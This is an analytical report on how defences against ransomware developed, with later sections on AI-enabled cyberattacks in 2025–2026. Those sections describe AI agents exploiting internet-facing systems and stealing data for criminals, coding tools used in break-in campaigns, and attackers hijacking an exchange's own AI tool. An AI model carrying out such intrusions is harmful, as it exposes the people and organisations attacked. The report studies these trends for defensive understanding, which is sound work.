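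Suppose a manufacturer believes that paying lowers the chance of publication by 20 percentage points, and publication would cost it $2 million. It should pay no more than $400,000. A law firm that trusts the gang far less might expect a reduction of only 5 points, but if exposing its clients' secrets would cost it $100 million, paying up to $5 million would still make sense. Victims can learn that paying does little to prevent publication, but that doesn't reduce the harm publication would cause. Learning therefore discourages payment for ordinary corporate data much more than for the most damaging secrets. Coveware expects the campaign to reach most of the Am Law 100, the hundred American law firms with the highest revenue.

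### The leak and a possible return to encryption

Events in 2026 gave even these victims more reason to doubt that paying would keep a breach secret, because the information can get out without the gang breaking its promise. In June, a gang called Icarus stole customer records through the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names. In September, ShinyHunters claimed to have hacked Cl0p, and experts warned that Cl0p's past victims would be in danger if the data leaked (Kobie, 2026, *‘Cyber criminal groups suffer from the same security weaknesses they routinely exploit’*). The Silent Ransom chats then revealed the names of several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret.

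Coveware thinks some gangs may respond by going back to encryption, because a victim whose systems are down is more likely to pay. Encryption takes more work, so the choice depends on how much more it earns. Suppose both kinds of attack bring in $400,000 from each victim who pays. If 15% of data-theft victims pay, a gang can expect $60,000 per attack. If a third of victims pay when their files are locked, it can expect about $133,000, so encryption is more profitable as long as it adds less than about $73,000 to the cost of an attack. If the data-theft payment rate falls further, encryption can cost more and still be more profitable.

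Such a shift would be bad for victims, since encryption is what shuts down factories and hospitals. Coveware's own cases showed little sign of it by September 2026, and the firm described that quarter as a further move towards pure data theft. The share of attacks that encrypted data rose slightly in Sophos's 2026 survey but was still well below its 2023 level.

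## Which responses shortened the ransomware lag

Criminals' income from ransomware began to fall again in 2024, after insurers, police, sanctions officials, security staff and victims had all responded in some way. It is hard to tell how much each response contributed, because payments had also fallen in 2022 and then set a record in 2023, with nearly all the same responses still in place. Something temporary must have contributed to the 2022 fall, and the 2024 fall could have had temporary causes too.

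The responses acted on different parts of criminal revenue, which is the number of attacks times the payment rate times the average payment.

| Response | Began | What it mainly changed | First visible effect | How long it lasted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' requirements | Late 2020 to early 2021 | Payment rate, by spreading backups and other tools | About a year | Still in force in 2026 | Weak, because higher prices hide any effect on claims |
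| Takedowns | Frequent from 2021 | Number of attacks, later also the payment rate | Days, for the targeted gang | Weeks to about two years | Fair for single gangs, weak for total attacks |
| Sanctions | December 2019 | Payment rate | Within about a year, for Evil Corp | Nearly five years, against a gang that kept changing names | Fair for one gang, weak overall |
| Security tools | Before 2019, in wide use from about 2021 | Payment rate, and how many attacks reach encryption | Once installed and working | As long as someone maintains them | Good for working backups, though only observational |
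| Refusal to pay | 2019 | Payment rate | By late 2020 | Close to its strongest in late 2026 | Good that it happened, weak on why |

The last column shows measured effects, which can differ greatly from the attention a response gets. Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, warn against equating publicity with impact. Takedowns, for example, get more publicity than successful backups because police announce them.

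Refusal to pay is partly a result of the other four responses. A victim with good backups, a strict insurer and a negotiator who worries about sanctions has more reason to refuse.

### How far payments really fell in 2022

Ransomware payments probably fell less in 2022 than the usual figures suggest. Chainalysis' *Ransomware Revenue Down As More Victims Refuse to Pay* (2023) put the fall at 40%, from $766 million in 2021 to $457 million in 2022. But investigators had had an extra year to find the 2021 payments. The first count for 2021 was $602 million, so comparing first counts gives a fall of 24%. Comparing the totals Chainalysis had a year after each first count, $766 million for 2021 and $567 million for 2022, gives 26%.

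Incomplete data therefore exaggerated the fall but didn't create it. Later tracing raised the totals for both 2021 and 2022 by about a quarter. If missing payments explained the whole fall, it should have brought 2022 up to the level of 2021. Banks' reports to FinCEN, part of the US Treasury, also show a drop from nearly $1 billion in 2021, according to Money Laundering News' *Has Ransomware Peaked* (2025). The size of that drop is unclear because FinCEN's figures conflict. The 77% rise it reports for 2023 implies about $620 million for 2022, but its three-year total leaves only about $270 million for that year.

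Fewer attacks and more refusals can explain a fall of about a quarter between them. Leak sites named 2,865 victims in 2021 and 2,566 in 2022, a drop of 10%. The share of Coveware's clients who paid fell from 50% to 41%, which is a drop of 18%:

0.90 × 0.82 ≈ 0.74

That would mean a 26% fall in revenue if the average payment stayed the same. The split between the two causes is less certain than the total, because leak sites mostly list victims who refuse to pay. If gangs posted every victim who refused and no others, attacks fell by about 24%, and the average payment must have risen by about a fifth.

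### Testing the explanations against 2023

The record payments of 2023 help separate the causes, because some of them should have faded by then and others should not.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the most obvious temporary cause of the 2022 decline. Hackers in both countries turned to the military effort, according to a report by the insurance broker Howden that Cohn covered for Reuters. If the war was the main cause, attacks should have recovered once criminals went back to making money. Publicly reported attacks did rise 70% in 2023, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments doubled to more than $1 billion in 2023* (2024), and FinCEN's count of incidents rose 25% that year after falling 14% in 2022. But the war can't explain why victims were refusing to pay more often, since that trend began in 2019. The recovery also fits any other temporary disruption, and nobody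 seems to have counted how many criminals the war diverted.

Fear of sanctions could have reduced ransom payments both temporarily and in the long run. Conti, the gang that earned the most in 2021, declared its support for the Russian government just after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Someone then leaked its internal messages, which suggested links to Russia's security service, the FSB. Conti wasn't under sanctions, but the FSB was, and many victims and incident responders decided that paying Conti was too risky. The gang announced its closure in May. Any fall in payments caused by its suspected FSB links should have reversed as its members moved to gangs without known links. Chainalysis traced Conti's leader and affiliates to several other strains, so this part of the fall was probably temporary. A general fear of sanctions should have lasted longer, but its effect is hard to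 tell apart from that of better backups.

Better backups and insurers' requirements should also have had lasting effects, because companies had little reason to remove their new defences in January 2023. If these measures worked, the payment rate should have stayed low, and revenue could have recovered only through more attacks or larger payments. That is roughly what happened. Chainalysis's payment rate, which Computing lists, slipped from 78.9% to 72.2%. Payments rose to 2.2 times their 2022 level, comparing the totals a year after each first count. With 70% more attacks, that gives

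change in average payment = 2.2 / (1.70 × 0.915) ≈ 1.41

The average payment would have risen by about 41%. FinCEN's median transaction also rose by about 41%, from $124,097 to $175,000. The match is a coincidence, since the figures come from different groups of victims, but both indicate that gangs recovered by attacking more and charging more.

Many gangs also switched in 2022 from encrypting data to only stealing it, according to TechTarget. Victims can more easily refuse to pay when their data is only stolen, so the switch could have lowered the payment rate even if victims' attitudes hadn't changed. It is also consistent with high revenue in 2023, since Cl0p's MOVEit campaign made over $100 million from a small share of its victims.

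The FBI's infiltration of Hive has the largest claimed effect of any single response. Chainalysis' *Ransomware Hit 1 Billion in 2023* estimated that gangs would have collected $500.7 million during the six months the FBI was inside Hive's network. They actually collected $290.4 million, and Chainalysis concluded that the operation may have prevented at least $210.4 million in payments.

This estimate is probably much too high. It credits one operation with the whole shortfall across all gangs, including any part that came from the war or Conti's collapse. If the six months it covers are the second half of 2022, payments were just as low in the first half, before the FBI got in, at about $277 million. The model's expected payments were calculated from the months before and after the operation, so the boom of early 2023 probably raised them. FinCEN recorded $96 million in payments to Hive from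 2022 to 2024, so for the estimate to be right, the operation would have had to prevent more than twice what American victims are known to have paid the gang. The FBI's help was valuable to the victims who got keys, but it can't explain most of the 2022 fall.

In 2022, a temporary drop in attacks probably coincided with a lasting rise in victims refusing to pay. Chainalysis came to regard that year as more an anomaly than a trend, according to Security Boulevard's *Ransomware Payments in 2023 Hit $1 Billion* (2024). That is true of ransomware revenue but not of the share of victims who paid.

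### Testing them again after 2023

Ransomware payments fell by 26% in 2024 if we compare each year's first count, or by 29% if we compare each year's total as revised a year later. The takedowns of ALPHV and LockBit, the splintering of the gangs and the fall in the share of victims who paid all happened close together, so we can't tell from timing alone how much each contributed to the drop.

In FinCEN's data, the number of incidents fell only 2%, but the average amount per incident fell about 32%, from $728,000 to $497,000. The median transaction fell just 11%. Gangs must therefore have lost mainly large payments. If ordinary victims had stopped paying, the number of incidents should have fallen much more, since most of FinCEN's incidents involve a payment.

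This pattern is evidence that the takedowns reduced ransomware revenue, because ALPHV and LockBit were good at extorting large companies. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* quotes Lizzie Cookson of Coveware, who said that no group quickly took over their share of the market, although this had happened after earlier closures. RansomHub did absorb many of their affiliates and named more victims than any other gang in 2024, but many newcomers went after small and mid-sized companies and demanded less. Splintering is therefore better seen as one of the ways the takedowns reduced revenue than as a competing explanation. However, the same pattern would appear if large companies had become better at refusing to pay.

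The monthly timing of payments is weaker evidence that the takedowns worked than it first seems. Payments in the first half of 2024 were slightly higher than a year earlier, even though police had acted against ALPHV in December and LockBit in February. After July they slowed by about 35%. If that figure compares the two halves of the year, gangs collected about $493 million in the first and $321 million in the second. But the first half included a record $75 million payment to a gang called Dark Angels and the $22 million payment over the Change Healthcare attack. Without those two payments, the fall would have been about 19%. Payments had also dropped in the second half of earlier years, though by less.

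LockBit's own income fell by about 79% between the two halves. Even this drop isn't purely the effect of the February seizure, because the first half includes the weeks before the seizure and the sanctions on LockBit's leader followed in May.

The strongest evidence that refusing to pay mattered comes from 2025. Claimed attacks rose sharply in both 2023 and 2025, but revenue more than doubled in 2023 and stayed flat in 2025. If the takedowns had been the only cause of the fall in revenue, criminals should have regrouped and restored their income, as they did after Conti closed. Continued police operations could explain part of the difference, since Coveware reported that the ransomware-as-a-service model had still not recovered by early 2025. But attacks were at a record high, and it is hard to see how police pressure could have kept revenue flat unless more victims were refusing to pay.

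Coveware jointly credits police, defenders and lawyers for the low payment rate in the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Coveware attributed the drop in payments that quarter to large companies refusing to pay and mid-sized ones paying less.

Victims' behaviour may have changed less than Coveware's falling payment rate suggests. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims whose data was encrypted had paid, close to the four-year average of about 50%. Coveware's rate may therefore have fallen partly because criminals increasingly steal data without encrypting it, which is a weaker threat. That shift would still be a success for defenders if criminals had turned to theft because companies could detect encryption early or restore their files.

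### Why the effects can't be added up

Each response changed how well the others worked. Insurers deserve part of the credit for the benefits of backups, EDR and MFA because they required them. Sanctions made negotiators more cautious, and Bill Siegel, Coveware's chief executive, said his firm would not pay if there was even a hint of a link to a sanctioned party. Insurers also became stricter about letting payouts be used for ransoms, though Chainalysis doesn't say how much of that came from sanctions. The LockBit takedown made it easier to justify refusing to pay, because it showed that the gang had broken its promises to delete data.

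Even without such links, the combined effect of two responses would not equal the sum of their separate effects. Suppose gangs carry out 1,000 attacks, half the victims pay, and the average payment is $200,000, so the gangs collect $100 million. Suppose also that better backups alone would cut the payment rate by a fifth, and takedowns alone would cut attacks by a fifth. Each would save victims $20 million, but together they would save $36 million, because some of the attacks that takedowns prevent would have hit victims whose backups already let them refuse to pay.

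In the Conti case, by contrast, sanctions on the FSB did little to stop payments until the leak exposed Conti's connection to the FSB, and the leak would have mattered much less without sanctions law. Conti might have kept nearly the same amount of money without the sanctions as without the leak, so giving each cause full credit would count the same loss twice. The war also helped bring about the leak, so war and sanctions aren't fully separate explanations for 2022 either.

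### If the responses had come earlier

We can use these figures to estimate what an earlier response might have achieved. But the estimates rest on a single history, and gangs would have adapted in ways we can't observe.

If the Colonial Pipeline attack had happened in May 2020 instead of May 2021, every later police operation would, at best, have come a year sooner. Ransomware revenue would then have started to fall in 2023, about five years rather than six after gangs turned to large organisations. A 26% cut in 2023 payments would have saved victims about $325 million, in addition to any damage it prevented.

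The real gain would probably have been smaller. Revenue peaked two years after the actual Colonial attack, so making ransomware a priority did not quickly reduce criminals' income. Police needed time to infiltrate gangs, and no American policy on pipelines would have stopped Cl0p from finding the MOVEit flaw. An earlier shock might not have changed the policy either. In October 2020, attacks on American healthcare providers forced ambulances to divert, and Charles Carmakal of Mandiant considered them the country's worst series of cyberattacks, according to The Record's *UK urged to get on forward foot with ransomware*. Cyber Command was already acting against ransomware infrastructure that autumn, but the Justice Department made ransomware a priority only after Colonial. Fuel queues in many states may have put more pressure on politicians than a hospital crisis did, or the pressure may have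 needed time to build.

If insurers had begun demanding backups and MFA in early 2019, two years before they did, victims might have saved about $340 million of the roughly $820 million they paid in 2020. This estimate rests on the most favourable assumption, which is that the demands caused the whole fall in the share of Coveware's clients who paid. That share would then have been 41% in 2020, as it was in 2022, instead of 70%. The estimate also assumes the same attacks and average payment, so that revenue falls in proportion to the share who paid.

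But insurers could affect only the companies they covered. If 30% of victims were insured, as in the British survey of businesses, and they accounted for 30% of payments, the saving would have been about $100 million. This figure would be higher if insured victims paid larger ransoms, as they may, and lower once other causes of the falling payment rate were counted. Gangs might also have moved to double extortion sooner once they found more victims could restore their files.

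Earlier insurance requirements still look more useful than an earlier Colonial attack, because they would have lasted and would have reduced payments before the gangs grew rich, but they also seem less likely to have happened. US cyber insurers were making good money in 2019, with a loss ratio below 48%, and any insurer that tightened requirements alone would have lost customers to rivals. A regulator or an industry agreement could have imposed common requirements, but insurers had little data on which ones worked.

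### What held each response back

Very little of the delay came from missing technology, because nearly all the useful tools already existed. The main exceptions were fixes for zero-days and a way to verify that criminals had deleted stolen data.

Weak incentives held back both insurers and the companies they covered. Insurers changed their terms only after about two years of rising claims. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future recalled that specialists were already stressing backups in 2019, but that organisations took a while to act on the advice. Small uninsured firms are still under the least pressure to follow it.

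Police had most of the legal powers they needed by 2016 but gave ransomware a low priority until 2021. They also had no authority in Russia, which was a harder problem. Siegel thought in early 2023 that the core of the business might be only a couple of hundred people, so arrests could have done great damage, but most of those people lived where Western police couldn't arrest them. That may be changing. *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem*, from the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, reports that the splintering of the business has pushed more operators into countries that might extradite them. TRM Labs thinks takedowns of single gangs will now achieve less on their own, while operations against the gangs' shared suppliers could achieve more.

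Poor coordination slowed sanctions and reporting. Britain sanctioned Evil Corp's members years after the United States did, and the American reporting rule was still unfinished in late 2026. Victims had a coordination problem too, because each ransom they paid helped finance attacks on others.

Victims also needed evidence that took years to accumulate, a point Coveware makes about the mistaken advice to pay gangs not to publish stolen data. More money or stronger laws could have allowed the operation against LockBit to happen sooner, but they could not have shortened the years it took to see how gangs treated the data they stole.

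## AI-enabled attacks and the defence against them, 2025–2026

While defenders were still adapting to ransomware, attackers started using AI. It can find software flaws, write attack code, imitate people and run many break-ins at once. Criminals did all of this without AI during the ransomware wave, but they needed skilled people and a lot of time. AI makes the work cheaper and faster, so it counts as an offensive capability even when the type of attack is old.

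### The first documented cases

Attackers used AI to imitate people before they used it to break into computers. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected the use of AI, begins with a fake kidnapping in April 2023 that involved a cloned voice, though the evidence for that case is thin. The first confirmed case came four months later, when fraudsters in Hong Kong applied for loans using *deepfakes*, realistic fake images or recordings of people. The entries for early 2024 include a deepfake video call at the engineering firm Arup and five state-linked hacking groups that used ChatGPT. FunkSec, a ransomware gang that seems to have used AI to help write its code, followed in December 2024.

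In every listed case from before 2025, AI only assisted a person. The last column of the table gives the number of cases in which AI carried out at least part of the attack itself.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out part or all of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

That share rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. These are counts of published reports, so part of the growth comes from more people looking for AI and writing about it. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers. An AI company can also see how people misuse its own models, but not how attackers use models they run on their own computers. The security company CrowdStrike found slower growth, with AI-enabled attacks nearly doubling in a year, according to *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*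 (Palmer, 2026). CrowdStrike's count also depends on what its investigators notice.

Several cases that became public in autumn 2026 involved *AI agents*, programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps on their own. Some ransomware affiliates used agents to exploit internet-facing systems and steal data, with a person approving the work. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026). An operation against targets in Japan used 44 agents, according to *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026). *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a ransomware gang called 3AM automated attacks on schools. Forlini (2026) writes in *Powerful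 new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that hackers are turning into "AI agent babysitters".

A count of break-ins alone can make an automated attack look much more harmful than it was. An attacker called CyberXero used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in a campaign that reached the administration pages of 429 websites. It stole more than 628,000 records, but from only four Ukrainian organisations, according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026).

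A defensive lag starts when an attack is first widely used, so the start date depends on which use of AI we mean. For deepfake fraud, early 2024 is reasonable. For break-ins that AI partly or wholly carries out, the list has no cases in January or February 2025 and only 13 in the whole year, which is too few to count as wide use. The 79 cases in 2026 come much closer, so the beginning of 2026 is a sensible start date, give or take perhaps six months.

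Official warnings fit this date. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said the most advanced AI could transform attack and defence within months rather than years (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). That summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real companies' systems during security tests. Most of them used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to gain the most over the following year, because agents no longer need detailed instructions (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

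### How much ransomware involves AI?

Two widely repeated figures put AI's share of ransomware at 80% or more, but neither measures how many attacks depended on AI.

The earlier figure comes from Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and a company called Safe Security. They had records of 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024, and concluded that AI drove 80% of them. What they counted was attacks by eight gangs that they classed as using AI:

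815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

2,272 / 2,811 ≈ 80.8%

The total includes every recorded attack by those gangs, whether or not anyone found signs of AI in it. If one LockBit affiliate used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 815 LockBit attacks would count as AI-driven.

The evidence that the gangs used AI at all is also weak. For LockBit and three others, the paper cites general overviews by CISA. For Akira, it cites an article warning that the gang was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period in question. The reference for Cactus is about how a security company detected and stopped the gang's ransomware. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both were self-spreading programs from 2017 that followed fixed instructions.

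Of the eight, the evidence is strongest for FunkSec, whose 74 attacks are 2.6% of the total. *AI Hacking Incidents* also lists a 2024 case involving Black Basta, but adding all of that gang's attacks would still leave the share below 10%. The 80% claim is therefore not a valid measure of AI-driven ransomware. Sivesind (2025) made the claim even stronger, writing in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the 2,272 attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence".

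CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, published in October 2026, reports that 84% of surveyed victims had experienced ransomware attacks in which criminals exploited AI. The headline misstates this share of victims as a share of attacks, which can be very different. Suppose 100 victims each suffer three attacks, and 84 of them each have exactly one that involves AI. Then 84% of victims have experienced an AI-enabled attack, but only 28% of the attacks (84 out of 300) involved AI.

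Victims also have trouble telling whether an attacker used AI. A well-written email could come from a model or from a criminal with good English, and investigators sometimes can't even tell how an attacker got in. In July 2026, two-thirds of ransomware victims in another survey said AI had made the attack more effective (Palmer, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*). The two surveys don't contradict each other, since an attacker can use AI without gaining much from it, but both record only what victims believe.

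Documented cases give a far lower number. The 177 AI-enabled attacks of every kind reported in 2026 equal less than 4% of the roughly 4,950 victims that ransomware gangs named in the first and third quarters alone. This is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because one case can cover dozens of victims and most attacks are never publicly investigated. The true share could lie almost anywhere between these figures. It is also a poor measure of danger, because it counts an attack in which AI corrected the spelling the same as one that AI agents ran from start to finish.

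### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. The case is useful because we can date most of its stages, from the first warning to the first working attacks.

One flaw had come up in 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in several years. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that engineers could not agree on how to fix it. Each option risked breaking existing websites, creating a new way to crash them, or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few people who understood that part of the code had other work. Work on the fix stalled and restarted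 for months. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, called this a structural failure and asked the companies that rely on PHP to pay for its security.

AI removed the main reason for waiting. The foundation had enrolled PHP in Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, and the security firm Calif began an audit as part of it. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working attack. The foundation dates the alarm to August. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) partly credits AI with turning bugs that had seemed impossible to exploit into a threat to most of the web.

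The foundation and its partners then prepared fixes in secret, but word leaked before they released them. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the foundation accused Chainguard, a software security company, of breaking the agreed silence. On the day of the release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) describes warnings across headlines and social media as organisations around the world rushed to respond.

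Someone may have tried to exploit the two PHP flaws before the fixes came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the release. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the first request resembling an attack reached one security company's decoy servers about 16 hours before the release. The decoys couldn't show whether such an attack would have worked, and some early requests may have come from researchers.

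By 26 October another network of decoys had received more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity set up a third group of decoys to make the attack easier, and recorded 35 attacks that succeeded in running commands. There were still no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation. On 23 October the security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but it withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

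| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the flaw entering PHP to the first warning, in the 2024 audit | More than a decade |
| From the first warning to the alarm over a working attack | About two years |
| From the alarm to the emergency fixes | About two months |
| From the fixes to published rules for detecting attacks | One day |
| From the fixes to confirmed working attacks on decoys | Five days at most |

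Bencherchali, Tait and Erdogan (2026) wrote the detection rules, in *Analytics Story*, for users of Splunk, a security monitoring product. Defenders moved quickly once they believed the danger was real, but for two years they had no proof that would settle the argument over the fix. AI supplied that proof, and it could do the same for other old bugs that maintainers have put aside as too hard to exploit. Criminals can search the lists of those bugs too.

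### Why mass attacks didn't follow

In July 2026, attackers worked out how to exploit a flaw called wp2shell within hours of the fix, according to ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation*. The first probe reached the company's decoys at 08:12 on 18 July, and mass exploitation was under way by midnight. The decoys recorded more than 11,500 sessions from 241 addresses in four days.

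Attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell far more often than wp2shell, but apparently with much less success, so the number of attempts is a poor guide to harm. PHP2Shell is harder to exploit because an attack has to corrupt a server's memory in a precise way that depends on how the server is set up. The wp2shell attacks used *SQL injection*, which inserts commands for a website's database into an ordinary request, and the same request can work on many sites.

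Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. Unpatched servers are the best test of this, because either fast patching or an exaggerated threat could explain the lack of mass attacks. If the attack had been easy to use, criminals would probably have taken over many unpatched servers within days, as they did with wp2shell, but nobody had reported this by 26 October. The alarm still seems reasonable given what people knew on the day. The chief executive of the security firm Trail of Bits has since said that the firm built an attack that works against ordinary servers. The firm has not released the code.

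The danger also continued after October. InfoQ reports that operators spent the first day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to confirm it had installed. The flaws affect every version since 5.4, but OffSeq lists fixes only for 7.4 and later, so sites on older versions must upgrade or stay exposed. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November researchers described another flaw that reopened the same path of attack.

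### More flaws than maintainers can fix

The discoveries in PHP were part of a much larger surge. By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

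Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has barely changed. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If the share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too:

2025: fewer than 50,000 × 1.4% = fewer than 700

2026: more than 100,000 × 1.4% = more than 1,400

The 2026 number could also grow, because attackers may start using some of these flaws later. But many of the newly recorded flaws have been in the software for years, and each one that defenders find and fix leaves one fewer for criminals to discover. The benefit depends on the fix reaching affected systems, because publishing it also shows attackers where to look.

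Fixes lag well behind discoveries. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find software flaws using its AI models, has a public ledger. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed. Some reports may be too recent for a fix, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Still, AI makes it possible to report thousands of flaws to projects that, like PHP, have only a few people able to fix them.

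The patch gap then delays the installation of a published fix. In 2025, before the surge, organisations took a median of 43 days to completely fix the flaws on CISA's list. Britain's NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, which is meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that such agents were not ready to rely on, because a bad patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. He advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and to keep improving their security in the usual ways.

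### Signs of rising harm

In September 2026 Martin found that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Ransomware gangs named a record number of victims that quarter, but the rise of 61–75% in a year was much smaller than the growth in fixes. Microsoft issued at least 12 times as many fixes in October as its monthly average in any earlier year. Attacks and fixes needn't grow together, since one flaw can be enough to attack thousands of organisations and most flaws are never useful to criminals.

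The fall in the price of access to a victim's network, from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, points to easier break-ins. The Record quotes Darkweb IQ, the firm that collected the prices, as saying that an "oversupply" of cheap access had flooded the market. The $14 million or so that Chainalysis traced to brokers in 2025 was roughly the same as in earlier years. If spending stayed level while the price fell that far, brokers sold about three times as many break-ins:

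$14 million / $1,427 ≈ 9,800

$14 million / $439 ≈ 31,900

The numbers are uncertain because the prices and payments come from different sources and Chainalysis expects to find more payments. Much of the access was "operationally constrained", meaning it was of limited use to the buyer, so lower quality may explain part of the price drop. Chainalysis attributes the drop to AI and *infostealers*, malware that collects saved passwords. AI is unlikely to explain all of it, since the first documented AI-assisted break-ins date from 2025, two years after the price series begins.

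Stronger evidence of a rise in attacks came in October. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms, most of which reported sharp increases that month. Among the 11 that gave a figure for their own incidents or cases, the median was an increase of about two-thirds. The number tripled at Sygnia, more than doubled at Cisco, and rose by 72% at Kroll and 27% at Booz Allen Hamilton. Sophos and Huntress saw no change in a year.

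These figures probably overstate the rise in harm. The firms used different baselines, and most sell protection against attacks. Some counted requests for help, which the PHP alarm could have prompted even where no one had broken in. Victims turned away by busy firms may also call several others, so one attack can produce several requests. Rapid7's incidents rose by 41%, but the number of severe ones stayed level.

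Some of the firms counted cases they had worked on, though, so attacks very likely did increase in October. How much of the increase came from AI is less clear. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, notes that Britain's prime minister and the Canadian government both blamed AI for recent attacks on public bodies. But the theft of about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, one of the month's best-known "AI" attacks, relied on AI less than that label implies. The attackers hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal argued that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026).

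Some specialists doubted that AI had made much practical difference. Connolly (2026), in *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026*, points out that Iran and Russia, both experienced in cyberattacks, used drones and other weapons against data centres that year, and asks why they didn't use AI if it could take down a data centre more cheaply and precisely. This is weak evidence about crime, because a country at war may want to destroy the building, which a cyberattack rarely does, while an extortionist needs the victim to survive and pay. Connolly was also writing in mid-October, before most of the surge reported that month.

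Whatever caused it, the surge left some victims without help. On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Responders can sometimes restore files without the victim paying a ransom, so a shortage of responders could make each attack more costly and push more victims to pay. Some criminals were short of people too. Sygnia's chief executive said that when one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. AI may have sped up break-ins more than the negotiations that follow. If so, gangs will have good reason to automate the negotiations next.

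## How long an AI-enabled harm window could last

The ransomware wave suggests that AI-enabled attacks will cause raised harm for years. The argument has three premises:

- Defenders took several years to bring down the harm from ransomware.
- Most of that delay came from institutions, not from missing technology.
- Institutions are still slow for the same reasons.

If all of these claims are true, defenders will probably need years to adapt to AI-enabled attacks too. But some of the claims are better supported than others, and the conclusion also depends on AI-enabled attacks being similar enough to ransomware for the same defences to work.

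### How well the premises hold

The estimate of "several years" is right on most measures. Criminals' income from ransomware took about six years to begin falling, the payment rate took two to four years, and the number of victims has not fallen. Six years is therefore a reasonable but imprecise central figure.

Institutions probably caused most of the delay, since backups, MFA and software updates all existed before 2018. Ransomware is therefore a better precedent for AI-enabled attacks on old weaknesses, such as reused passwords and unpatched servers, than for attacks that need a new defence.

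The weakest premise is that institutions are still slow for the same reasons. In 2018 a company with terrible security could buy cyber insurance, and the US Justice Department did not treat ransomware as a priority. Both had changed by 2021. If recognising the problem took about three of the six years, and defenders don't have to repeat that stage, the lag for similar attacks might be about three years.

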